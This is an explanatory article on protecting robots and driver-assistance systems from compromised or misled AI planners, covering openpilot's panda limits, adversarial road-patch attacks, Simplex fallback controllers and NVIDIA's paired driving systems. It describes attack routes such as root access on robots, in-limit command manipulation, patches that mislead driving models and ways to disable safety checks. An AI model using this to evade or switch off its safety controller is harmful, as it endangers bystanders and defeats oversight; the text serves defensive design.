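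All of these checks can fail together if they run on a computer that the intruder controls. With root access, the intruder can copy the signing keys, add permissions and raise the speed limit. On the G1, Unitree had stored one important key where any program on the robot could read it, even without root access.

### Separating conversation from motor control

The robots in these cases ran conversation, networking and motor control on computers that trusted one another. According to Хакер, the computer that Laflamme compromised on the G1 runs the camera and speaker as well as the motors. A mistake in the code that stores chat documents was therefore as serious as one in the code that moves the legs.

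A simple calculation shows what this costs. Suppose a robot has ten components that outsiders can reach, each with a 5 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. If a flaw in any of them exposes the motors, the chance that the motors are exposed is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

If an attacker can reach the motors only through a flaw in the motion controller or in the program that passes commands to it, the exponent falls from 10 to 2 and the chance falls to about 10 percent. The 5 percent figure is invented, and real flaws aren't independent, but having fewer components that can reach the motors is an advantage whatever the exact numbers are.

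Huang, Li and colleagues recommend separating the conversational interface from motor control. The cheapest way is to run the chat software on the same computer as the motor control, in a separate account with few permissions. This would limit many mistakes, but the separation fails if an intruder gains root access from that account.

A separate computer for motion gives stronger protection if it accepts only a direction, a speed and a stop command. It would reject files, programs and changes to its safety settings, and would enforce its own speed limit. An intruder who took over the chat computer could still make the robot walk, but would have roughly the same control as someone who had misled the Jackal's planner.

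Software updates could undo this separation. If the motion computer installs whatever the chat computer sends it, an intruder on the chat computer can remove the speed limit. The motion computer has to check the manufacturer's signature on each update itself and refuse older versions with known flaws. It also needs a direct connection to a distance sensor, because a compromised chat computer could falsely report that the way ahead is clear.

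Isolation has a drawback for researchers and developers, who need direct control of the motors. A physical switch on the robot could give them that control while requiring someone to be present to turn it on. Some owners also want root access for good reasons. Qu and his colleagues used their findings to unlock movements that Unitree had disabled on a cheaper G1, and Mayoral-Vilches argues that owners currently have to hack these robots to secure them properly.

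For owners who don't want to do that, Mayoral-Vilches suggests connecting the robot only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and turning off Bluetooth. These steps would block the Bluetooth attacks and keep most strangers off the robot's network. They would not stop someone in the room from speaking to the agent, and they can't separate the agent from the motors. Only the manufacturer can separate them, for example by putting the final check on a separate safety processor, as the driving system openpilot does.

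## openpilot: an open-source driving system with a separate safety processor

openpilot is driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. It steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road, and anyone can read and modify its code. According to Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, it works with more than 300 car models and has over 10,000 users.

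openpilot's driving model is a neural network that plans a path from camera images. It is not a language model and takes no spoken or written instructions, so nobody can jailbreak it by rewording a request. openpilot is relevant here because every command must pass checks on a small separate processor, called the panda, before it reaches the car. The panda would apply the same checks if a language model were driving.

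### What the panda checks

The computers that control a car's steering, brakes and engine exchange messages over shared wiring called a CAN bus. openpilot drives by sending the kind of messages that the car's own lane-keeping and cruise control would send. *Welcome to panda*, the introduction to the panda's code, describes a microcontroller that runs safety rules written for each type of vehicle.

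The rules come from a companion project, *opendbc*. When the panda starts, it sends nothing to the car until the software selects a safety mode. comma.ai's release versions leave out some of the most permissive modes, such as one that allows all messages.

The panda also tracks whether the driver has allowed openpilot to control the car. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an older post by comma.ai, explains that this permission begins when the driver turns on cruise control and ends when the driver cancels it or presses the brake. Without this permission, the panda blocks any control messages openpilot sends from the main computer.

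Even when openpilot has permission to control the car, its commands must stay within fixed limits, which Chen and colleagues give as 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for braking. The braking limit reduces the harm from a false command, but it also restricts useful braking. From 50 kilometres per hour, a car braking at 3.5 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop, twice as far as under firm braking. In an emergency, the driver or the car's own emergency braking has to brake harder, but some cars turn off their emergency braking while a system like openpilot is active.

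### One steering command on a Toyota RAV4

Toyota's steering accepts torque commands in its own units. *openpilot Safety*, an older version of comma.ai's safety document, gives the limits for Toyotas and notes that both the panda and the main software enforce them. Torque must take at least 1.5 seconds to rise from zero to its maximum. Because the software sends about 100 commands per second, each command can raise the torque by at most 10 units.

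Suppose a RAV4 is driving straight with no steering torque, and a fault or an intruder makes the main computer command 3,000 units at once.

| Check | Limit | Command of 3,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control on, brake not pressed | required | passes |
| Size of the command | 1,500 units | fails |
| Rise since the last command | 10 units | fails |
| Excess over the torque the motor is producing | 350 units | fails |

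The panda blocks the command. It would also block a command for 1,500 units, because the demand rises too fast. An intruder could reach the maximum by starting with 10 units and adding 10 with each command. This would take 150 commands, or 1.5 seconds, if the motor kept up. The driver could stop this at any point by pressing the brake.

Newer code lets some Toyotas reach full steering torque in one second. Torque is allowed to fall faster, from the maximum to zero in 0.6 seconds, which makes sense because releasing the wheel is usually safer.

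These limits assume that the power steering behaves as its manufacturer intended. If someone modifies a car to apply its strong low-speed steering assistance at highway speed, a command within the limits can produce far too much torque, and no check outside the steering system can make that safe.

### How far a permitted command can move the car

comma.ai's current safety page, *Safety*, requires that the car never change course too quickly for the driver to react. It also states what the limits allow: at maximum steering, the car can move one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds.

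That is enough to leave the lane. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, calculate that a typical car crosses the edge of its lane after moving 0.735 metres sideways on a US highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road. They put a driver's average reaction time to a hazard at 2.5 seconds. If the sideways acceleration is constant, the distance moved is roughly

y = 1 m × (t / 0.9 s)²,

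so the car leaves a highway lane after about 0.8 seconds and has moved 7.7 metres, about two lanes, by the time an average driver reacts.

A driver whose hands are already on the wheel may react sooner, and overpowering openpilot takes little force. But by the 2.5-second standard, the limits don't meet comma.ai's own requirement.

Tightening them enough would make the system useless. To keep the car in a highway lane for 2.5 seconds, the panda would have to restrict sideways acceleration to

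a = 2 × 0.735 / 2.5² ≈ 0.24 m/s².

At 100 kilometres per hour, the car could then follow only bends with a radius above about 3.3 kilometres. Any limit that lets a car take ordinary bends also lets it steer out of a straight lane, because the panda has no camera and can't detect whether the road is curving.

In *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022), Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues simulated an intruder who altered openpilot's commands but kept them within the panda's limits. The car got dangerously close to the vehicle ahead, stopped for no reason or left its lane in 83.4 percent of 1,440 runs, and it crashed in 44.5 percent of runs.

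The outcome depended heavily on the surroundings. Steering to the right caused a crash in all 240 runs, while steering to the left caused a crash in one of 240. The limits were the same in both directions, but the car started in a lane near the right-hand guardrail, on a road that curved left.

The simulated driver prevented almost none of these hazards, partly because the researchers designed it to notice only warnings, speeding, and braking, acceleration or steering that exceeded the limits, so it would miss most attacks that stayed within them. A real driver would probably notice a car slowing to a stop on an empty road. But the steering hazards arose after about 1.4 seconds on average, too soon for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react.

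### The Dirty Road Patch

An attacker can make openpilot issue harmful commands within the safety processor's limits without breaking into the software. At USENIX Security 2021, Sato and colleagues presented an attack that uses a printed road patch with grey marks resembling dirt. The marks made openpilot's model detect a bend in a straight lane, so the software steered to follow it. The attack requires white-box access, which is easy to get because openpilot's code is public.

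The panda's limit on how fast steering may change made the attack harder. Misleading the model in a single camera image moves the car only about 0.3 millimetres sideways at 72 kilometres per hour. The patch therefore had to keep misleading the model from one image to the next as the car's movement changed the view. The researchers predicted these changes with a simple model of the car's motion, and made the patches 24 to 36 metres long.

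Researchers tested the attack on 40 ten-second clips from real drives, half on highways and half on local roads. They tried to push the car left and right in each clip, making 80 cases. An attack succeeded if the car would have left its lane within 2.5 seconds. The faintest patches worked in 97.5 percent of cases and the more visible ones in all of them. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average. Fewer than a quarter of 100 people surveyed said they would take over from the system on seeing even the most visible patch.

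In these 80 tests, the researchers calculated the car's movements instead of driving a car over a printed patch. In a driving simulator, the attack made the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck every time. The researchers also replayed the attack's effects in a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials even though its emergency braking was on. These trials show what the steering error can do to a real car, but they are weaker evidence that a patch on a real road would cause that error.

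The software version dates from December 2019. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) proposed a defence that made the car rely less on the model's predictions when they were uncertain. In simulation, this reduced the sideways error from 0.8–1.2 metres to 0.1–0.4 metres. The car stayed in its simulated lane, but an error of 0.4 metres would be too much on the narrower local roads in Sato and colleagues' calculation.

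### A test of a newer version

Chen and colleagues tested openpilot 0.9.7, the latest stable version at the time, in a simulator. They altered the driving model's output by amounts taken from earlier attacks instead of making new patches. The study therefore measures the effects of a successful patch, but doesn't test whether a patch would still work on the newer model.

One attack falsified the distance to the car ahead, another falsified the curve that openpilot should follow, and a third falsified both. With no protection, every attacked run ended in an accident. The simulated car also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, mostly when the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop. The researchers then added a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds, a copy of the panda's limits, and automatic emergency braking.

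| Protection | Accidents prevented, false distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and panda limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Emergency braking using the falsified data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, panda limits and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

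When the driver was alert, adding the limits made little difference against either attack alone, as one would expect if most of the false commands were within the limits. The researchers did not test the limits by themselves.

The fall from 69.2 to 38.3 percent in the last column is puzzling. Chen and colleagues attribute a similar fall to emergency braking that overrode the driver's steering, but this case involved no emergency braking. The panda in a real car can't restrict what the driver does with the wheel and pedals, so this result is weak evidence that limits cause accidents.

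Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident when the attack falsified the distance. It prevented far fewer when the attack falsified the steering, because a car can leave its lane with nothing in front of it to trigger the braking. Drivers who reacted faster prevented more accidents. Against the steering attack, a driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5 percent of accidents, compared with 40 percent for one who took 3.5 seconds.

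On an icy road, a driver, the limits and emergency braking together prevented 18 percent of steering accidents, down from 47 percent. The braking in this test relied on the falsified data. A fixed limit on commands is the same however slippery the road is.

### Who can change the safety code

The panda's code has an open licence, so anyone may change it, but only comma.ai decides what goes into the company's own version. In September 2025, for example, a volunteer's contribution for newer Toyotas needed the company's review because it changed the safety code. The company accepted it with the new function restricted to debug builds. Automatic tests have to run every line of the safety code and check the rules for each supported type of car.

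comma.ai has less power over modified copies, known as forks. Its safety page tells developers not to weaken the driver monitoring, which uses a camera to detect distraction, or the checks for excessive steering and acceleration. A fork that changes the safety code can't use the openpilot name and has to pass the full set of safety tests, including new ones for whatever it changed. comma.ai bans forks that break these rules, and their users, from its servers.

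A ban takes away online services, but the car will still drive with the modified code. The policy works best on large forks that depend on comma.ai's goodwill. One of these, sunnypilot, repeats the rules in its *Prohibited Safety Modifications* and also threatens to ban offending devices from its own channels. It forbids any change that would keep openpilot accelerating or braking after the driver presses the brake, or make it resume when the driver releases the brake. This rule doesn't mention steering, so a fork could keep steering while the driver brakes without breaking it.

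Owners can also build and install their own panda software, including the modes that comma.ai leaves out. This is reasonable for research on a closed track, but it means that the panda, though independent of the driving model, is not independent of the owner and may not be independent of an intruder. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues warn that an attacker might disable the panda's checks or bypass them by sending messages from another point on the car's wiring.

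### Autoware and Apollo

Autoware, an open-source system for driverless vehicles, has a comparable layer in software. Autoware's *vehicle interface failure analysis*, written for an earlier generation called Autoware.Auto, describes a program that checks commands before passing them to the vehicle. If commands stop arriving, the program can turn on the hazard lights and slow the vehicle. Another program, the safety state machine, can check requests to change the vehicle's state and warn if a change takes too long.

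Several of these steps are optional, including the slowing down and the state machine. The interface is also ordinary software that receives its commands over DDS, the messaging standard that Unitree's robots use. A developer could run it on a separate computer from the planner, but the design doesn't require it.

Baidu's Apollo, another open-source driving system, has a program called Guardian that can stop the car when monitoring software reports a failure. This helps if a sensor or program stops working, but a planner that is running normally may not trigger it even if it has been misled. In 2019, researchers including Sara Rampazzi, who later led the Florida work on striped patterns, used false laser signals to make Apollo's software detect obstacles that weren't there. Braking for an obstacle is a valid command, so a check on the command alone would allow it. The same check would also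 allow a trip to the wrong destination if a misled language-model planner had chosen it.

### Without a driver

comma.ai's older post notes that in a system supervised by a driver, "doing nothing is always a safe option". When the panda blocks a command, the driver is still there to steer. If the same processor blocked the commands of an unattended car on a bend, the car would leave the road.

A robot dog can usually just stop, and limits on speed are more useful for a slow machine, since people nearby can get out of its way. If bystanders are two metres away and need 2.5 seconds to react, a limit of

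2 m / 2.5 s = 0.8 m/s

gives them time to move. The panda's approach could therefore work quite well for a robot dog at a slow walking pace, if the language model can't raise the limit. It wouldn't protect a toddler who doesn't move, or keep the dog away from a staircase.

A remote operator could replace some of the driver's judgement, for example when a robot can't determine whether it may pass a barrier. Operators are much less useful for preventing sudden swerves, because video and network delays add to their reaction time. In Chen and colleagues' tests, even a driver inside the car who reacted after 3.5 seconds prevented only 40 percent of steering accidents. An unattended car needs a controller that can use its own view of the road to predict, within a fraction of a second, where a command would take the car, and that can bring the car to a safe stop instead of only blocking the command.

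## A simple controller that can overrule the learned one

openpilot's panda can block a bad command, but it can't drive the car. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed a more complete arrangement, the Simplex architecture. It lets a machine use a capable controller that nobody has verified, because a simpler, verified controller takes over before the machine gets into a state it can't recover from. *S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity".

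### Recoverable states

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes an advanced controller that runs the machine in normal operation, a baseline controller that only has to keep it safe, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance, but they don't have to certify the advanced controller, which could be a driving model such as Alpamayo, or a language-model planner and the software that carries out its commands.

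The baseline controller can be very simple. Auto GCAS, a system that keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a predefined roll and pull-up maneuver, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

Choosing when to switch is harder. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the machine within those limits from then on. A robot dog running towards a wall at 2 metres per second, half a metre away, is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the dog can't stop in time.

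The decision module therefore has to act early. At each check, it works out which states the machine could reach before the next check, and switches to the simple controller if any of them would be unrecoverable. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that, under this rule, a machine that starts in a recoverable state will always stay in one.

This guarantee doesn't depend on how the advanced controller behaves, so it holds even if an attacker has jailbroken the model, hidden a backdoor in it or misled it with a sign. But the decision module must have correct measurements and a correct description of how the machine moves.

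The decision module can also return control to the learned controller once the machine is safe and stable, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). The condition for returning control should be stricter than the condition for taking it. Otherwise control could switch back and forth many times a second at the boundary.

### The stopping-distance test

If stopping is safe, the baseline controller only needs enough room to brake. Suppose a machine moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to detect an obstacle and start braking, and then slows at a constant rate *a*.

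During the delay it covers a distance of *vt*. Braking takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). The stopping distance is therefore

d = vt + v²/(2a).

A collision with a stationary obstacle is still avoidable as long as the distance to it, *D*, is greater than *d*.

| | Robot dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 m/s | 15 m/s (54 km/h) |
| Delay | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |
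| Braking | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Distance covered during the delay | 0.4 m | 4.5 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 0.67 m | 18.75 m |
| Stopping distance | about 1.1 m | about 23 m |

The planner's response time doesn't appear in the formula because the baseline controller doesn't wait for the planner. If the controller did wait, the dog would need 2.7 metres with a planner that takes one second to answer, and almost 15 metres with one that takes seven seconds, as GPT-5.5 did in the October 2026 experiment with the Go2.

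At 1.1 metres, the dog has to start reacting immediately, so the decision module should hand over before that point. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds, a misled planner could speed the dog up between checks. If the dog can accelerate at 3 m/s², it will cover about 0.2 metres before the next check and reach 2.3 m/s, and it will then need another 1.3 metres to stop. The decision module therefore has to hand over at about 1.6 metres. If something else caps the dog's speed at 2 m/s, handing over at 1.3 metres is enough.

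*A Distributed Simplex Architecture* describes a general version of this margin. It multiplies the fastest rate at which the machine's state can change by the time between checks, and shrinks the recoverable region by the result.

People also move. The dog needs almost 0.9 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 1.2 metres in that time. To stop before they meet, the dog has to start reacting when the person is about 2.3 metres away.

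The braking rate is hard to know in advance. If ice reduced the car's braking from 6 to 2 m/s², the car would need 61 metres to stop, and a decision module that assumed a dry road would hand over far too late. The module would also hand over too late if striped patterns caused it to overestimate *D*.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch leaves the advanced controller alone until the margin runs out, and then takes over completely. A control barrier function applies the same test gradually. It starts with the distance left over after stopping,

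h = D − vt − v²/(2a).

If *h* is positive, the machine has room to spare. At zero it must brake now, and below zero it is too late. The safety filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

For a dog heading straight for a stationary obstacle, *D* falls at the rate *v*, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration *u*. This gives

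dh/dt = −v − (t + v/a)u,

so the filter must keep the acceleration at or below

u ≤ (αh − v) / (t + v/a).

With α = 2 per second and the same robot dog at 2 m/s, the limit changes with distance as follows:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 1.93 m | 2.2 m/s² |
| 2.0 m | 0.93 m | −0.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0.43 m | −1.3 m/s² |
| 1.07 m | 0 m | −2.3 m/s² |

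At three metres, the filter still lets the planner speed the dog up. At two metres, the dog has to slow down slightly whatever the planner commands, and the required braking increases as it gets closer. A dog that had obeyed the filter would already have slowed down before reaching the distances in the last two rows. This simplified version treats the delay only as extra distance, while a full design would model it directly.

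A machine that can also turn has many safe commands to choose from. The filter then picks the one closest to what the planner wanted:

minimise ‖u − u_planner‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

A harmless command passes through unchanged, and a dangerous one changes only as much as necessary.

Filters have drawbacks too. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that they can chatter, meaning their output jumps rapidly between commands, and that methods which calculate all reachable states during operation need a lot of computing power. It favors Simplex for machines with small computers.

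*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) tries to soften the abrupt handover by mixing the two controllers' outputs,

u = w₁u_advanced + w₂u_baseline.

Ordinary Simplex gives one controller a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. Intermediate weights make the transition smoother, but according to the 2026 work, such blends are difficult to certify. One reason is that the average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands drives the vehicle straight into the tree.

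A motion filter can also enforce limits based on a language model's interpretation of the surroundings, as CORE does when it marks areas for a robot to avoid. CORE's model needed several seconds per image, which may be acceptable for a wet floor but is too slow when someone steps out from behind a shelf. Li and colleagues warn that the delay added by a safety measure can make a correct decision come too late to be useful. The distance-based limit therefore has to run without waiting for the model.

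### NVIDIA's paired driving systems

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software for cars uses a related arrangement, running a learned driving system and a conventional one in parallel. NVIDIA says the learned system includes Alpamayo and describes the conventional one as a safety-certified system for perception and planning.

According to TechInformed, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that when confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system".

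The diagram in a product brief from NVIDIA (2025) includes checks for anomalies, uncertainty and violations of safety rules. The car follows either a validated plan from the learned system or a fallback plan.

This resembles Simplex, but a Simplex decision module switches by calculating whether the machine can still recover, not by using the model's confidence. An evaluator that relied mainly on confidence would be much weaker against an attack, because a misled model may be quite confident. In the CHAI tests, for instance, GPT-4o treated the attacker's sign as evidence that it was safe to drive on.

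The rule-based checks should be more useful in this case. They include functions, such as automatic emergency braking, that NVIDIA describes as deterministic and staying within defined bounds. If these functions use correct distances, they can stop the car regardless of Alpamayo's confidence.

The published descriptions don't give the conditions for a handover, the time it takes or the rate of false alarms. Without this information, outsiders can't work out how well the evaluator would protect a car whose driving model has been misled.

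NVIDIA's fallback is also far more complicated than an aircraft's pull-up manoeuvre. It has to detect other road users, predict their movements and plan a path. Some of this complexity is unavoidable, since a car on a bend can't safely stop steering, but the complexity makes the fallback harder to verify. Even a conventional system can contain trained networks that recognise pedestrians or lanes.

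Huang claimed that "every single line of code, the chip, the system" was safety-certified. Kani makes narrower claims in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. The operating system, DriveOS 6.0, conforms to the strictest level of the car-safety standard ISO 26262, and the testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations requirements for complex electronics. These assessments are useful, but they don't show that the evaluator will switch in time when someone attacks the driving model.

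### What is on the road

Parts of the arrangement are already in cars on sale, but the city-driving system was only reaching its first customers in December 2026.

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses DRIVE AV, and Kani says the software helped the car earn its top Euro NCAP safety score in 2025. That score covers functions such as emergency braking, lane keeping and pedestrian protection. It is evidence that the car's conventional protections work well, but it doesn't measure how well an evaluator chooses between two driving systems.

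MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, the city-driving product, steers, turns at junctions and stops at traffic lights along a route to a destination. According to TechInformed, NVIDIA expected to launch its first car with Mercedes-Benz in the US in the first quarter of 2026. NVIDIA itself gave the end of the year. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* page, updated in November, now gives the first half of 2027 for Germany and the US.

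Selected customers in California, Stuttgart and Munich were due to get early access to Mercedes-Benz's driving assistant in December 2026, according to Infobae's *Mercedes-Benz lanzará en 2027 un asistente de conducción* (2026). CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* reports that the company announced regulatory approval in Germany on 20 November.

Mercedes-Benz already sells a system with the same name in China. But it developed that version with the Chinese company Momenta, so drivers' experience there is not evidence about NVIDIA's evaluator.

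It is unclear whether the first German and American cars will run Alpamayo. TradingPedia's *Mercedes Deepens NVIDIA Alliance for Auto-Driving Tech* (2026) reports an October agreement to combine Mercedes-Benz's operating system with NVIDIA's Alpamayo Stack in next-generation driving systems. The companies gave no launch date.

Driverless cars are further off. *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* (Soares) describes a planned robotaxi that runs learned and conventional systems in parallel. NVIDIA (2026) expects to launch robotaxis with Uber in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027. As of October, none of the European projects on NVIDIA's platform was a full commercial service, according to *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* (Potter).

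| System | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking and similar functions in the CLA | in cars on sale |
| City driving with NVIDIA's software, Germany and US | early access due in December; wider launch in the first half of 2027 |
| City driving with Momenta's software, China | available |
| Next Mercedes-Benz generation with the Alpamayo Stack | announced, no date |
| NVIDIA robotaxis with Uber | first launches planned for the first half of 2027 |

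In the city-driving system, the driver is still the last fallback and has to keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible for the car. In Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, a journalist had to intervene twice during an hour in San Francisco. The car tried to pass a stopped bus without enough room to pull back in, and stopped in the middle of a street for a stop sign that didn't exist. Mercedes-Benz paid for the trip, and two errors in one drive are too few to give a reliable error rate.

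The imaginary stop sign shows a limit of a parallel safety system. Stopping gradually on a clear road doesn't put the car on course to hit anything, so a collision check wouldn't intervene. The driver fixed the problem by tapping the accelerator.

### What independence requires

Running the simple controller as a separate program gives only partial protection if it shares a computer with the learned one. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the Simplex guarantee fails if an operating system fault crashes the baseline controller or the decision module. An intruder with root access could deliberately stop either one.

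*S3A* therefore puts both on a separate chip. Its decision module also monitors the main computer's behaviour, so it could detect some intrusions before the machine makes a dangerous movement.

NVIDIA isolates safety functions to different degrees in cars and robots. In cars, a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated parts, keeps failures from reaching safety-critical functions. For robots, NVIDIA offers a computer module with a "safety island", a section with its own power, clocks and connections to other devices. The island protects better against shared faults than the hypervisor does, because it can keep running when the main part of the module fails.

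The safety controller also needs its own sensor data. When distances were falsified in Chen and colleagues' openpilot simulations, emergency braking was far less effective if it relied on the falsified data. NVIDIA says its paired systems provide redundancy in sensing, but its 2025 diagram has a single block for sensor data. Two systems that interpret the same misleading image could make the same mistake, even if one uses a trained model and the other uses rules.

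No component that takes instructions from the model should be able to turn the safety controller off. This can be difficult when the protection interferes with work. Inside a trailer, for example, an autonomous forklift's own sensors may mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles and slow it to a crawl. NVIDIA's design uses warehouse cameras to check whether people are near, and mutes the forklift's onboard safety system if they aren't. The protection returns when someone enters the loading area or the cameras stop working properly.

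A fixed program on the safety island issues the muting command, which is much better than letting a language model issue it. But that program relies on an AI system to detect people on camera. If the system misses a worker, the program may leave the forklift's protection off when the worker needs it. NVIDIA goes too far when it says that safety and productivity are "no longer in tension". A more cautious design would keep a low speed limit and a contact sensor active at all times and mute only the sensors that cause false stops.

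Huang said that the Mercedes-Benz cars would keep receiving newer versions of Alpamayo. In a strict Simplex design, updating the driving model doesn't affect the safety guarantee, because the decision module doesn't rely on that model. But if the evaluator uses the model's confidence, engineers have to test the model and evaluator together again after each update. The safety controller also needs its own signed updates.

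The fallback has to work when other parts fail. Some designs described in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* check new commands during operation and use a stored safe sequence if the check doesn't finish in time. A car could similarly keep a recent, verified path to the roadside and follow it if the driving model stops responding. If the safety controller itself stops sending its regular signal, a simple hardware timer can trigger a stop.

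One voluntary standard and two regulations cover parts of this, but none prescribes a Simplex controller or a separate safety computer. ISO 26262, a voluntary standard for car electronics whose current edition dates from 2018, requires stricter engineering for more dangerous functions and evidence that less critical software can't interfere with them. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life and to show that each type of vehicle is protected against them. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The EU Machinery Regulation, which covers many robots but not ordinary road cars, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and to build control systems that withstand reasonably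 foreseeable attacks.

### When stopping is dangerous

The stopping-distance test assumes that a stationary machine is safe. That is usually true of a robot dog on a level floor, but not on a staircase or in front of an emergency exit. A drone would fall if it stopped its motors in the air.

A sudden stop on a motorway endangers the people behind. Mercedes-Benz's hands-free motorway assistant works at up to 130 km/h in Germany. At that speed, a following driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react covers 90 metres before braking. If both cars brake equally hard, the driver needs a gap of at least 90 metres to avoid a crash.

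A car also needs to detect obstacles early enough to stop. With the same delay and braking as in the example above, its stopping distance at 130 km/h is about 120 metres. A safety controller whose sensor is reliable only up to 80 metres can't guarantee that the car will stop in time at that speed, so it would have to impose a lower speed limit.

These cases call for a better fallback than an emergency stop. According to Jalopnik, Mercedes-Benz's system pulls the car over if the driver ignores repeated warnings to touch the wheel. Its emergency functions can also steer around an obstacle when that is safer than braking. Both manoeuvres require a view of neighbouring lanes, which makes the fallback harder to verify.

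An attacker may also want to trigger the fallback. False obstacles made a commercial drone stop suddenly in the DoubleStar experiments. A controller that stops whenever safety is uncertain therefore gives attackers a way to block a road or disable a delivery robot. Being stopped is usually less harmful than a collision, but the risk is a reason to keep the fallback brief, record its cause and let a remote operator help the machine continue.

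### Too many interventions

Safety margins can make a machine useless. A robot dog moving at 2 m/s that must start braking 2.3 metres from anyone walking towards it would hardly get through a busy corridor. Slowing down greatly reduces the space it needs. At about 1.2 m/s, the same dog can stop within half a metre for a stationary obstacle. A filter that lowers the speed gradually is therefore more practical in a crowd than a switch that waits and then stops the dog completely.

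False alarms also add up quickly. A decision module that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks per hour. If one check in a million triggers a false handover, a car will have one about every 28 hours of driving. A thousand cars that each drive an hour a day will have 36 false handovers a day.

As the forklift example shows, an operator has a strong incentive to switch off a protection that interrupts work too often. Designers should therefore measure false handovers as carefully as missed dangers, and publish both measurements.

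A controller that guarantees safety must allow for the worst case, so it will sometimes brake when a skilled human wouldn't. Better sensors and a more accurate model of braking can reduce the safety margin without weakening the test. Lowering the threshold without these improvements makes the machine more useful but less safe.

### Harm without a collision

A Simplex controller can protect only against dangers that its designer can define in terms of the machine's state, using easily measured quantities such as distance, speed and tilt. It is harder to measure whether a robot dog is secretly filming someone, which it can do from three metres away without reducing its safety margin.

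A simple extra rule can help, such as keeping the camera off unless the owner presses a button. But deciding whether each photograph amounts to spying requires interpreting people and their intentions. A controller that did this would be complex, hard to verify and open to some of the same attacks as the planner.

Plan checkers such as RoboGuard, along with limits on who may give the dog orders and receive its pictures, are a better defense against these harms.
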